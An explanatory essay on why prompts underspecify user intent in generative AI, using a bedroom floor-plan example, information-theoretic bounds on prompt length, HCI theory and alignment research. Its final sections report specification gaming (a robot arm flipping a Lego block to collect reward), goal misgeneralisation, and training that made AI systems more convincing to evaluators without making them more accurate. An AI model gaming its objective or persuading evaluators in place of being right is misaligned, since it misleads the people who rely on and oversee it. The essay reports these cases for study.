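# The specification gap in prompt-based generative AI: what users can and cannot state in words

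## What the specification gap is

Generative AI models produce images, three-dimensional scenes, text or computer code from a prompt, which is a request usually typed in ordinary language. The specification gap is the difference between what a person intends and what their request conveys to the system. Intent covers everything the person wants from the output, including preferences they have not put into words or have not yet noticed. The specification is whatever they give the system, such as a prompt, a drawing, a layout or an example.

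A user wants a picture of a bedroom seen from above. The room measures four metres by five and holds a bed, a desk, a wardrobe, an armchair and a bookcase. The bed is 1.6 metres wide and two metres long, with its headboard against the top wall, half a metre from the left corner. The desk is 1.2 metres wide and stands against the middle of the right-hand wall. The other three pieces also have definite positions and sizes. Seen from above, each piece is roughly a rectangle, which takes five numbers to describe: two for its position, two for its sides and one for its angle. The five pieces therefore take 25 numbers. The user types "a bedroom seen from above with a bed, a desk, a wardrobe, an armchair and a bookcase", which contains none of them.

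That prompt is underspecified because a vast number of different pictures satisfy it. Suppose the system returns a bedroom with all five pieces, but with the desk on the left and an armchair nearly as large as the bed. The picture contradicts nothing the user typed, but they reject it because it breaks implicit constraints, which are requirements they have but did not state.

### Three sources of failure

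A desk can end up in the wrong place because the user did not know or did not say where it should go, because the prompt described the place poorly, or because the model did not follow the description.

Users leave things out of prompts for several reasons. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) traces a request from the output a person envisions, to the set of outputs they would accept, to the words, to the result, and classifies the omissions along the way. Some users have a clear intention and expect the listener to infer it from context. Some have latent preferences, so they discover that they care where the armchair goes only when they see it in front of the door. Others delegate. They have no place in mind for the wardrobe but trust the system to choose sensibly, so a wardrobe across the window is still a failure. Only an indifferent user accepts every variation. The prompt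 looks the same in all these cases, so it is hard to tell from prompts alone how much of the gap comes from the user.

Another user knows exactly where the desk goes and tries to say so. Everyday spatial words mostly express categorical relations such as "left of", "on" or "near", which sort arrangements into classes without giving a distance. The 25 numbers are metric information. The user can state them in English, but has to work them out and type them, and picturing a room does not supply its measurements in centimetres. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) uses the term "asymmetric expressibility" for the finding that people state theme and mood easily but struggle to state layout and scale.

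A user may also write that the desk stands against the right-hand wall and get a picture with the desk on the left, even though the words were sufficient. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of failure in such cases. A photorealistic picture that omits requested details shows a failure to interpret the request, while a complete picture of poor quality shows a failure to execute it. Both are failures of the model if the request was clear.

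The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. Users who have not decided what they want need something to react to. Terry and colleagues describe how the image generator Midjourney returns several pictures and lets the user ask for variations on one. A system can also ask questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant decides before drawing whether to ask the user another question. Neither approach helps much when users already know the layout they want but cannot describe it. They need another control channel, meaning any input through which a user can change the output. World Labs (2025) added a tool called Chisel to its text-to-3D system Marble for this purpose. Users block out a scene with boxes and planes and specify the visual style in a text prompt. If the model disregards clear instructions, more questions and longer prompts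 may achieve little, and the developer has to improve the model.

### How a model uses a prompt

Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. First, a text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent what the words mean. The network that removes the noise receives these vectors at every step, together with the half-finished picture, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. To train the network, developers add noise to a captioned picture, give the network the noisy version and the caption's vectors, and correct its estimate of the noise. Over many such examples, the network learns which pictures go with which words. Engineers say that the text "conditions" the generation, meaning that it makes some pictures more probable than others.

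In this basic scheme, the desk's position has no separate input, so the encoder puts whatever the prompt conveys about it into the same vectors as the style and lighting. A better encoder helps. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses a large language model as its encoder because such models handle long prompts, counting and relations among several objects well. But the network still has to turn "1.2 metres wide" into a patch of the right size, and it had little to learn this from if its training captions seldom gave measurements. In that case, it is hard to tell how much of an error comes from the limits of words rather than the limits of the model.

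The model must put the desk somewhere, even if the prompt doesn't say where. The position depends partly on the starting noise, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different bedroom. The rest comes from defaults that the model learned in training. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a request for a wedding cake, which may always produce a tall, tiered, white one. The paper distinguishes attributes that a model adds unasked from requested details that it renders wrongly.

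Layout seems to be among the things that take shape early in generation. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a finished picture from the generator's internal activity partway through. The generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, took 28 steps. By step 6, the language model could already answer questions about object placement, viewpoint and brightness that the prompt had left open, and later steps improved those answers only a little. Its answers about textures, clothing and colours improved much more as generation went on. Later steps could still alter the picture, but this order suggests that the generator fills in an unstated layout in roughly the first fifth of the process, before much of the picture is visible.

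A model's defaults can also override an explicit request. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts, with each set describing one scene. One prompt left a social attribute open, one asked for the stereotypical attribute and one asked for its opposite. In scenes where the model Qwen-Image showed the stereotype every time the prompt left the attribute open, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but 54% of requests for the opposite. Asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every image they sampled. They had picked scenes in which the model already leaned towards the stereotype, so the figures describe strong defaults, not prompts in general. The figures also cover only images of people. If room layouts behave the same way, a user who asks for the bed in the middle of the room will be less likely to get it than one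 who asks for it against the wall, even if both requests are equally clear.

Many systems now rewrite the prompt before the encoder receives it. According to *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), this is common practice among open models. Its own rewriter expands "five apples" into a description that gives the apples positions, because the generator then miscounts less often. *Lens* (2026) has a similar component, the "Reasoner", that turns ambiguous requests into detailed prompts. For the bedroom, such a rewriter could supply positions for all five pieces of furniture. The generator would then have a full specification, but the positions would be guesses, and the result may be as far from the user's intent as before.

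Text-to-3D systems often build on image models. *PSGS* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first parses the text into structured spatial relations, then generates a panorama, and then constructs a 3D scene from overlapping views of it. The paper notes that data pairing text with 3D scenes is scarce. *SphericalDreamer* (2026), which presents another such system, acknowledges that systems relying on image models for this reason may inherit the models' faults.

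### Norman's gulfs and the gulf of envisioning

Researchers in human-computer interaction described the user's side of this problem long before there were prompts. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, distinguished two gulfs, now usually associated with the psychologist Donald Norman. The gulf of execution separates a person's goals from the commands that a system accepts. The gulf of evaluation separates what the system displays from the person's judgement of whether they have reached the goal. In their example of the second gulf, an operator wants to control how fast a water tank fills but has only a meter for the current level, and so has to watch the meter and work out the rate.

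Hutchins and colleagues ask two questions about any interface language: can users say what they want in it, and can they say it concisely? English can express the bedroom's furniture plan, but not concisely. In a floor-plan editor, the user just drags a rectangle to the wall. Hutchins and colleagues also contrast interfaces built as a conversation, in which people describe a world to an intermediary, with interfaces built as a model world, in which people act on the objects themselves. A prompt box returns to conversation. A floor-plan editor is easier to use for layout, but a language fitted closely to one domain loses generality, and the editor has no command for "cosy".

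A generated 3D bedroom takes longer to evaluate than a picture of the bedroom, which users can judge at a glance. As Pyae points out, users have to move through the 3D space to judge its scale and layout, and each new attempt requires processing time and another walk-through.

Norman's later account of interaction has seven stages, and the second is forming an intention. Designers mostly took that stage for granted. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that with language models it becomes the hard part. The user no longer has to learn menus and commands, which narrows the gulf of execution, but must foresee what a good result would be like and what the model needs to be told to get there. They call this distance the gulf of envisioning and divide it into three gaps:

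- The capability gap is the user's difficulty in working out how the task should go, in enough detail for the model to carry it out. Someone who asks for a two-page text in one page has rarely settled what to keep.
- The instruction gap is the difficulty of putting an intention into words that have the desired effect, when a small change of wording can change the output a great deal.
- The intentionality gap opens at the end. A user who stated only a goal, and skipped the planning, has no worked-out idea against which to judge the result.

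The last of these is easy to see in the bedroom example. Anyone who draws the plan by hand must decide how much space to leave in front of the wardrobe. Someone who types a one-sentence prompt doesn't have to decide this, and may accept a picture without checking whether the wardrobe doors have room to open. Subramonyam and colleagues add that people tend to fixate on the first output they see and refine it locally.

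The names of the gaps vary between papers. In *Envisioning*, Subramonyam and Seifert (2025) use "intentionality" for uncertainty about what the task should be and "capability" for uncertainty about what to expect from the model, which is close to the reverse of the 2024 usage. The 2024 paper is theoretical, supported by an analysis of existing interfaces, and does not measure how large any gap is. All three gaps concern what the user does not know or cannot formulate, so a model that ignores a clear instruction about the desk falls largely outside the scheme. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as a central unsolved problem.

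### The specification problem in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The specification problem is its version of the same difficulty, that of giving a system a complete and correct statement of what is wanted. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the whole alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers can actually optimise. In one experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers more accurate. The report calls this goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system draws the wrong lesson from its training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same distinction between specification failures and generalisation failures.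 The alignment problem resembles the bedroom example only loosely, because a prompt asks for one picture, which the user can inspect and reject, whereas a training objective shapes what a model does across many situations that nobody will check. A body of formal results deals with what happens when such an objective leaves something out.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal arguments can establish how long a description must be to specify an output to a given precision, regardless of who writes it or which model receives it. Experiments are needed to measure how close real users come to that limit.

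Experiments in which people describe space to other people rule out the model as the cause of errors. If a human listener with a floor plan and five cardboard rectangles also puts the desk in the wrong place, a diffusion network can't be at fault. When the speaker can see the target layout, uncertainty about the goal is ruled out too, and the remaining difficulty is mostly in putting the layout into words. The comparison with prompting is imperfect because human listeners share assumptions with the speaker that a model may lack.

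Researchers can use the same device with a model in place of the listener, by giving users a target picture to reproduce. The results measure steerability, which is how well a user with a given goal can get a model to produce the best output it can generate. They do not separate the effects of wording from those of the model, and the design excludes users who do not yet know what they want. The best evidence about those users comes from observing ordinary prompting, where people have their own intentions and researchers can watch those intentions change after a picture arrives. However, researchers can see the intentions only through what people type and say about them.

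To measure a model's errors separately from problems in users' wording, a researcher writes an unambiguous instruction, such as "the desk is to the right of the bed", and checks whether the picture matches it. A high score shows that the model can follow such instructions, but it doesn't show whether users write them.

Experiments with incomplete instructions hold the task fixed and vary how much of it the words convey. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) did this on 120 tasks with models that control robots. They compared a natural request ("I want the objects sorted by color") with a command that names every action, object and destination, and attributed the difference in success to what the request left out. They attributed failures that persisted under the full command to an execution gap. The models did fairly well when they had to find an object from a description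 of the scene, and much worse when they had to work out the task itself or its separate steps. Even fully explicit commands worked more reliably one at a time than all together. This method separates the model's share of the failures from the rest, but it does not show whether a person left out a detail because they did not think of it or because they could not express it.

Comparing text with other inputs can help identify the cause of a failure. If a user fails with a prompt but succeeds with a sketch of the floor plan, then they knew what they wanted and the system could produce it, so the failure lay in the words or in the model's handling of them. However, a model that accepts sketches has usually had extra training to do so, and part of its advantage may come from that training.

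## Formal arguments about language as a way to specify an output

Information theory can measure how much a prompt conveys, and therefore how long it has to be. In a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Wagner and colleagues use it to argue that natural language should not fully replace formal languages such as program code or musical notation. They define a formal language as one with fixed rules for which expressions are allowed and an unambiguous meaning for each. Their central result, the specificity crossover theorem, is that beyond a certain degree of exactness, describing an output in natural language takes at least as long as writing it directly in the formal language.

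### The ladder of specification

People can talk about anything, and they manage it by leaving out whatever the question at hand does not require. Wagner and colleagues sort utterances by how much they leave out, on what they call the ladder of specification:

- Overspecification gives more than the listener needs, as in "a cat, not a dog". The extra words cost effort but protect against misunderstanding.
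- Full specification states every detail that matters in the domain, as program code or an exact colour value does. "At 3 o'clock" falls short of this, because listeners allow a few minutes either way unless the speaker adds "exactly".
- Pragmatic underspecification leaves the listener to work out things the speaker does have preferences about. It covers the unstated intentions, latent preferences and delegated choices of the bedroom example.
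- Indifferent underspecification leaves open only what the speaker really does not mind.

Formal languages specify an output completely, but only within their domain. For example, the command x = 1 + 2 determines what value the computer stores but not where in memory it stores it, which doesn't affect the result.

The paper then treats every constraint, stated or implicit, as a yes-or-no test on an output. The acceptable outputs are those that pass every test.

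### From the intended picture to the result

Let Y be the picture a user envisions, T the task (which determines the set of pictures they would accept), U the words they type, and Ŷ, read "Y-hat", the picture that comes back. Wagner and colleagues assume that each depends only on the one before it:

Y → T → U → Ŷ

The user drops details they don't care about in going from Y to T, and details they expect the model to infer in going from T to U.

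Two quantities measure how much of the intention gets through. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to identify the envisioned picture, given how common each possible picture is. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. The mutual information I(Y; U) is the number of bits by which reading the words reduces the uncertainty about Y. For any chain of this form, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality gives

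I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y)

The result cannot reflect the user's intention more closely than the prompt does. A model given no information about the desk may still put it in the right place, but only by luck or because most people put desks there. The same limit applies to prompt rewriters, because the positions they add contain no further information about this user's room.

The inequality depends on the chain being the right description. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) uses the same chain as an analogy and lists what a rigorous version would need, including evidence that the output depends only on the prompt and not on other signals about the user. A system that remembers the user's previous rooms fails this condition. The inequality holds again if the memory is counted as part of U, but the user did not have to type the memory, so the result no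 longer limits how short the prompt can be.

### Task specificity, the translation gap and the crossover

Task specificity, σ (sigma), is the smallest mutual information between the envisioned and the generated picture that makes the result acceptable with a probability above 1 − ε. Here ε (epsilon) is the failure rate the user will tolerate. If the user will accept only the exact picture, σ equals the entropy H(Y). If all pictures are equally likely and the user would accept one in eight of them, σ is three bits.

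Wagner and colleagues describe σ = 0 as the case where any output is acceptable, but under their definition, σ is 0 whenever at least one output would satisfy every user. If all users wanted the headboard against the top wall, a model could put it there by default and would need no bits from them, even though most other positions would be failures. Good defaults therefore lower the specificity of a task even when users are just as particular about the output.

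A general language is also inefficient for describing a special subject. An efficient code has short expressions for common things, but ordinary language has them for what people often talk about, which differs from what often appears in pictures. Bananas in pictures are usually yellow, for instance, but people seldom say "yellow banana". Let p_M be the distribution of outputs in the domain M, and p_NL the distribution to which natural language is fitted. The translation gap, Δ_trans, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_M from p_NL, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outputs from M with a code fitted to p_NL instead of p_M. If seven in eight bananas are yellow and the rest green, but language is fitted to equal frequencies of the two colours, it uses one bit for each banana's colour. A code fitted to the pictures uses 0.54 bits on average, so the gap is 0.46 bits.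 The paper also proves that the average gap grows with the differences among the domains that one language has to describe.

The two costs follow, where L is the expected length of a description in bits:

L_NL(σ) ≥ σ + Δ_trans

L_formal = H(Y) + R_formal

R_formal is the redundancy of the formal language, meaning its length beyond the theoretical minimum. A formal description states the whole output however little of it the task requires, so its length does not depend on σ. The threshold is the specificity at which the two costs are equal:

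σ* = H(Y) + R_formal − Δ_trans

When a task's specificity is below σ*, natural language may be the shorter way to specify the output, but it is not guaranteed to be. At or above σ*, it cannot be shorter. The threshold matters only if R_formal is smaller than Δ_trans. Otherwise, σ* is at least H(Y), and no task's specificity exceeds H(Y).

Wagner and colleagues illustrate the scale of the problem with a colour image of 250 by 250 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 2 to the power of 1,500,000 possible images. A character from an alphabet of 32 carries five bits, so singling out one image takes 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel.

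They note that the images people want are a much smaller set, and compression research gives an idea of how much smaller. The learned image code in Gong and Gong's *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (2026) uses about 2,500 nats for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is about 3,600 bits, or 720 characters at five bits each. English carries less information per character. Gong and Gong put a thirty-word caption at about 100 nats, and at that rate the whole code would correspond to 750 words. This estimate is low because the code reproduces the image only approximately, and a faithful copy takes several times more. Even so, the description would take something like a few pages rather than a novel.

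Some bits in an image also matter more to its user than others. Gong and Gong prove that a code can be optimal for reproducing pixels at every length even though its first half carries no information about the caption. The largest differences between pixels in photographs come from lighting and broad areas of colour, which captions rarely mention. Someone who cares about the furniture plan can ignore most of the bits that describe them.

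### How many bits the bedroom takes

Suppose each of the five pieces of furniture stands parallel to the walls, so that two coordinates and two dimensions describe it without an angle. Suppose also that the user distinguishes 100 values for each number, roughly one every five centimetres. If the values are equally likely, choosing one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. The twenty numbers together take about 133 bits, and the ten that give positions take about 66.

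Suppose the user describes the positions only by relations, stating for every pair of pieces which is further left and which is further forward. Five pieces make ten pairs, so this takes twenty statements. Together they fix only the left-to-right order and the front-to-back order. Each is one of 120 possible orders, so the two carry 2 × log₂ 120, or 13.8 bits. About 53 of the 66 bits needed to specify the positions remain open, and about seven quadrillion arrangements still fit the description. Ten two-digit numbers, two for each piece, would specify the positions completely.

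| What the user states | Bits conveyed about the layout |
|---|---|
| The names of the five pieces | 0 |
| Every left/right and front/behind relation | 13.8 |
| All ten coordinates, to two digits | 66 |
| The first digit of all twenty numbers | 66 |
| All twenty numbers, to two digits | 133 |

The 133 bits are an upper limit. A model needs fewer bits from the user if it has learned that beds come in a few standard sizes, wardrobes usually stand against walls, and two pieces of furniture cannot occupy the same floor space. The 13.8 bits still have some value. *Why Compress What You Can Generate?* (2025) tests how well GPT-4o can rebuild an image from a description of it. In one example, a thirty-word description without spatial terms led to pictures with left and right reversed, while another with the same word limit that used terms such as "left foreground" preserved the arrangement better.

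The calculation shows that the crossover theorem's limit concerns the length of a description, and a room's layout can be described briefly. The line "bed 10 00 32 40" places the bed half a metre from the left wall and against the top wall, and makes it 1.6 metres by two. Five such lines specify the plan to within a few centimetres and fit easily into any prompt box. They work only if the user knows the numbers and the model's output matches them, and the theorem addresses neither condition.

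### Where the proof fails and where it holds

The lower bound on prompt length is wrong when specificity is zero. If σ = 0, the model needs no information from the user, so an empty prompt is enough, but the bound still requires a length of at least Δ_trans. The error is in the last step of the proof, which correctly establishes that the words must carry σ bits but then adds the whole translation gap. That gap is the average extra length required to describe a complete output. For a user who describes only the desk, the bound should add no more than the part of that extra length needed for the desk.

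Without the surcharge, only the weaker bound L_NL(σ) ≥ σ remains. This bound alone does not produce a crossover, because σ is never greater than H(Y) and a formal description is never shorter than H(Y) on average.

The argument works again near full specificity. A user who needs the exact output has to describe all of it and faces the whole translation gap, so natural language needs H(Y) + Δ_trans bits and the formal language needs H(Y) + R_formal. The formal language needs fewer bits if its redundancy is smaller than the translation gap. In that case, the threshold above which it is more concise lies somewhere below full specificity, but the formula may put it too low. Suppose that a notation for the bedroom has no redundancy and that the translation gap is 30 bits (an invented figure). The formula puts the threshold at 103 of the 133 bits. If the gap instead grows in proportion to how much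 the user describes, the threshold is about 109. If the gap comes mostly from the finest details, the threshold is close to 133.

Wagner and colleagues point out that redundancy in English lowers the threshold further, because real sentences are longer than the theoretical minimum. They do not estimate the translation gap for any real domain. Their clearest example is pictures of white noise, where every pixel is random and no formal description can be shorter than the pixels. This proves that a crossover can exist, but it is little help in locating the crossover for pictures of bedrooms.

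### Whether numerals count as natural language

"Bed 10 00 32 40" meets the paper's definition of a formal expression because the order and meaning of the numbers are fixed. But the sentence that explains it ("measure from the top left corner in steps of five centimetres") is ordinary English, and so are the numerals when someone reads them aloud. If numerals count as natural language, the translation gap for a layout is little more than that one sentence, and the crossover hardly matters for furniture plans. If they count as formal, the theorem holds, but a user can switch to the formal language within the prompt. Wagner and colleagues allow for such mixtures, which they call hybrid systems, and recommend them.

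An experiment with captions suggests that the switch is worth making if the model has learned to use the numbers. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared prose captions with structured ones, which have named text fields for the scene, each object's attributes and the coordinates of a box around it. They trained the same image generator separately on 15 kinds of caption, keeping the pictures and the amount of training fixed. Lengthening the prose barely changed the training error, but adding fields to the structured captions steadily lowered it. Of the fields they removed one at a time, the description of the overall scene mattered most, followed by the boxes.

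Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the captions' content changed along with their format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using coordinates instead of prose. The longer prose captions restated the same core facts, while the fuller structured captions added facts. The result still fits the information-theoretic account, in which extra words help only if they carry extra information. It also shows that plain text can give an image generator coordinates without a separate input for layout.

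### What iteration and learning change

The theorem describes a single attempt, but in practice users try again when the model guesses wrongly or they discover new preferences. Wagner and colleagues argue that this makes natural language less efficient, because users repeat themselves and overspecify. They cite logs in which Midjourney users' prompts grew longer over successive attempts.

But once a picture is on the screen, the user can describe changes relative to it. "A bit further left" is enough of an instruction because the picture supplies everything else, and the user need not know any measurements. Specifying the whole bedroom still takes the same amount of information, about 133 yes-or-no answers, and choosing one picture out of four conveys at most two bits, the equivalent of two such answers. Iteration is therefore quick when the model's defaults leave only a few things to correct,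 but slow when the user has to convey an unusual room from scratch.

Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes a similar case for software in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*. Brooker argues that people have always specified programs in vague natural language, and that this works because developers apply common sense and ask questions, such as whether a "daily average" should be the mean or the median. On this view, repeated attempts are not failures of language, because they are how people arrive at a specification.

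Formal languages also require hidden effort, because users have to learn them. Wagner and colleagues accept that this raises the threshold but think it should not eliminate the crossover. For an occasional user, however, it can. Suppose the effort of learning the notation is divided by the number of times a person uses it, and the result is added to L_formal. Once that share exceeds Δ_trans − R_formal, the threshold rises above H(Y), and no task is specific enough to reach it. An architect who draws plans every day uses a drafting program often enough to justify learning it, but someone furnishing one bedroom may do better with a rough description in words.

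Length is an imperfect measure of effort, because working out the twenty numerals may take longer than typing a page of prose.

### Dijkstra's objection

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra opposed programming in natural language decades before any machine could do it. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1978), he disputes the idea that the amount of work is fixed and that a machine which understands English would take over part of it. He replies that communicating across an interface is itself work, and that a badly chosen interface can add to the labour on both sides. He cites the history of mathematics as evidence, arguing that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that modern mathematics needed the symbols introduced by Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole.

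For Dijkstra, the great virtue of formal texts is that a few simple rules govern what anyone may do with them, which excludes a great deal of nonsense. He argues that native languages feel natural because they make it easy to write nonsense without noticing. For example, a user describing the bedroom can write that the desk is to the right of the bed, the bed to the right of the wardrobe, and the wardrobe to the right of the desk. Each clause sounds reasonable, but no room satisfies all three. A user who gives coordinates can't make this mistake, because any three numbers have an order. The user can still put two pieces of furniture on the same spot, but a simple program can detect that.

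The problems with the crossover theorem do not affect this argument, because it does not depend on bit counts. It is strongest where people need to check or reason about a specification, as with program code. It matters less for a picture that the user can judge by eye, because nonsense in the prompt tends to show up in the result.

### Whether better models remove the need for formal languages

The opposing view is that these are limitations of present technology. Wagner and colleagues quote Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who announced in June 2025 that the new programming language is called "human". Syme (2025) argues more cautiously in *On Natural Language Programming* that well-written natural language is now sufficient to guide computers through useful tasks repeatedly. A companion piece compares the practice to constraint programming, in which the programmer states conditions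 and the computer looks for a solution. In *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?*, Syme (2025) argues that what critics call ambiguity is often useful generality, and that the skill often lies in specifying less.

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez defends Dijkstra's side in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that comes with a written specification from which a coding agent is supposed to build it in any programming language. Much of the specification is effectively code, with database fields, formulas and step-by-step algorithms, and it is one-sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation. When Gonzalez had the coding agent Claude Code build the program in Haskell, the result had several bugs, and after repairs it still made no progress on a trivial task. One trial with an agent from early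 2026 cannot show whether the specification was incomplete or the agent too weak. The specification's resemblance to code is harder to attribute to the agent, though Gonzalez suspects that an AI wrote much of the text.

Wagner and colleagues reply to the optimists that the translation gap is a property of language and remains however capable the model becomes. This is true of the gap as they define it, but their definition leaves out how much a better model can infer. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, proposes a measure that includes this inference. In its simplest form, a prompt is worth b bits for a given output if it makes the model 2^b times as likely to produce that output. For models that reason before answering, the measure also counts the reasoning that the prompt saves. A prompt's value depends on the model and has little to do with the prompt's length, since a short hint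 can be decisive and a long prompt may not help at all.

Pass developed the measure for text, but it also applies to the bedroom example. If a model puts the desk exactly where the user wants it once in 10,000 attempts without being told the position, and every time when told, the instruction is worth 13.3 bits. A better model, which has learned that people like desks near windows, might put it there once in 100 attempts without being told, and the same instruction is then worth 6.6 bits. Such improvements reduce how much users have to state when their wishes follow from information the model can learn.

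A model cannot infer arbitrary choices, so the prompt has to state them. Pass's extreme example is a random string, which a model cannot reproduce reliably unless the prompt supplies it. The string therefore keeps nearly its full value as a prompt. A furniture plan is only partly arbitrary, since some positions follow from the doors and windows and others depend on how the person wants the room. In software, more of the details follow from the program's purpose, and many different programs would serve that purpose equally well. This may be why the optimists mostly use code as their example. Even for software, Brooker expects programmers to return to formal notation when exact answers matter or when nobody would notice a wrong one.

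## What alignment theory says about objectives that leave things out

Formal notation makes a specification exact, but not necessarily complete. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets the reward for each outcome. Even a reward function written in code, with none of the vagueness of a prompt, can leave out something the designer wanted.

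*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything. The designers wanted the red block to be "on top of" the blue one, a categorical relation, but they rewarded a height that usually goes with it. A fuller reward would also require the red block to be the right way up and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

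Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. A weaker learning algorithm might never have found the trick, so errors in the objective can matter more as algorithms improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists methods for discovering such loopholes as needed research.

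### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) distinguished three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants. The design specification is the objective they give the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. The Lego arm did what its reward function rewarded, so the failure was a mismatch between the ideal and design specifications.

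A system can also fail when its objective is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it had an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and collected negative reward. It had learned to follow its partner, which in training had produced the same behaviour as finding the right order.

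In another of their examples, they gave the language model Gopher a prompt containing ten dialogues about expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the model asks for the values of the unknowns and then answers. When a user then asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?", although its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values.

In the bedroom example, the ideal specification is the user's intent, the design specification is the prompt, and the pictures reveal the model's effective objective. Whether the user forgot to mention a desk or could not describe it, the desk they wanted is in the ideal specification but missing from the design specification. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) similarly divides delegation into conveying goals to an agent and translating those goals into actions.

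### What a system should follow

The ideal specification could itself mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system and raises difficulties for each:

- Instructions are what the person says. Taken literally, they lead to the fate of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that.
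- Expressed intentions are what the person means. To grasp them, a system may need a thorough understanding of language and culture, and the intention may still be misinformed or harmful.
- Revealed preferences are what the person's choices show. Many different reward functions fit the same choices, and everyday choices say little about emergencies.
- Informed preferences are what the person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Such a person could still want to harm someone.
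- Interests are what is objectively good for the person. They do not settle what to do when people's interests conflict.
- Values are what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Someone has to decide whose values count.

Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these. Complaints about prompting are mostly about the gap between instructions and intentions. A bedroom with an armchair in front of the door follows the instruction to include an armchair, but it isn't what the user intended.

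Both the alignment scheme and the bedroom example assume that the person has a settled preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a system should treat preferences as evidence of what matters to them, not as the target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly construct their preferences while using the system. A system could therefore score well by changing what its users want. And a user who discovers where the armchair should go only by seeing the pictures had no complete ideal specification to put in the prompt.

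### A model of omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, whose values make up the state s = (s₁, ..., s_L). The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model represents with a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

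The person cannot change the world directly and has to work through a machine, which the paper calls a robot. The person gives the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and the proxy utility either reaches the highest value the resources allow or grows without limit.

The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would increase, so the state would not be final. In a bedroom, the shared resource is floor space. A planning program that maximises only storage keeps adding wardrobes until nobody can walk across the room.

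The paper's example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose that every floor is zero and that the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7. It raises the two rewarded attributes equally, at the equal expense of the others:

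| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy works well at first because revenue and engagement were too low. Past the point where utility peaks, further gains in the proxy reduce utility, and the last 0.14-point gain reduces it by 1.86 points.

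The result also depends on the floors. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 3, the process would end with revenue and engagement at 6.4 each and a utility of 18.8, which is better than the start. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome gets arbitrarily bad. One is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any given level of utility. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) The other is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. When both hold, choosing different attributes for the proxy or a different optimisation method does not help.

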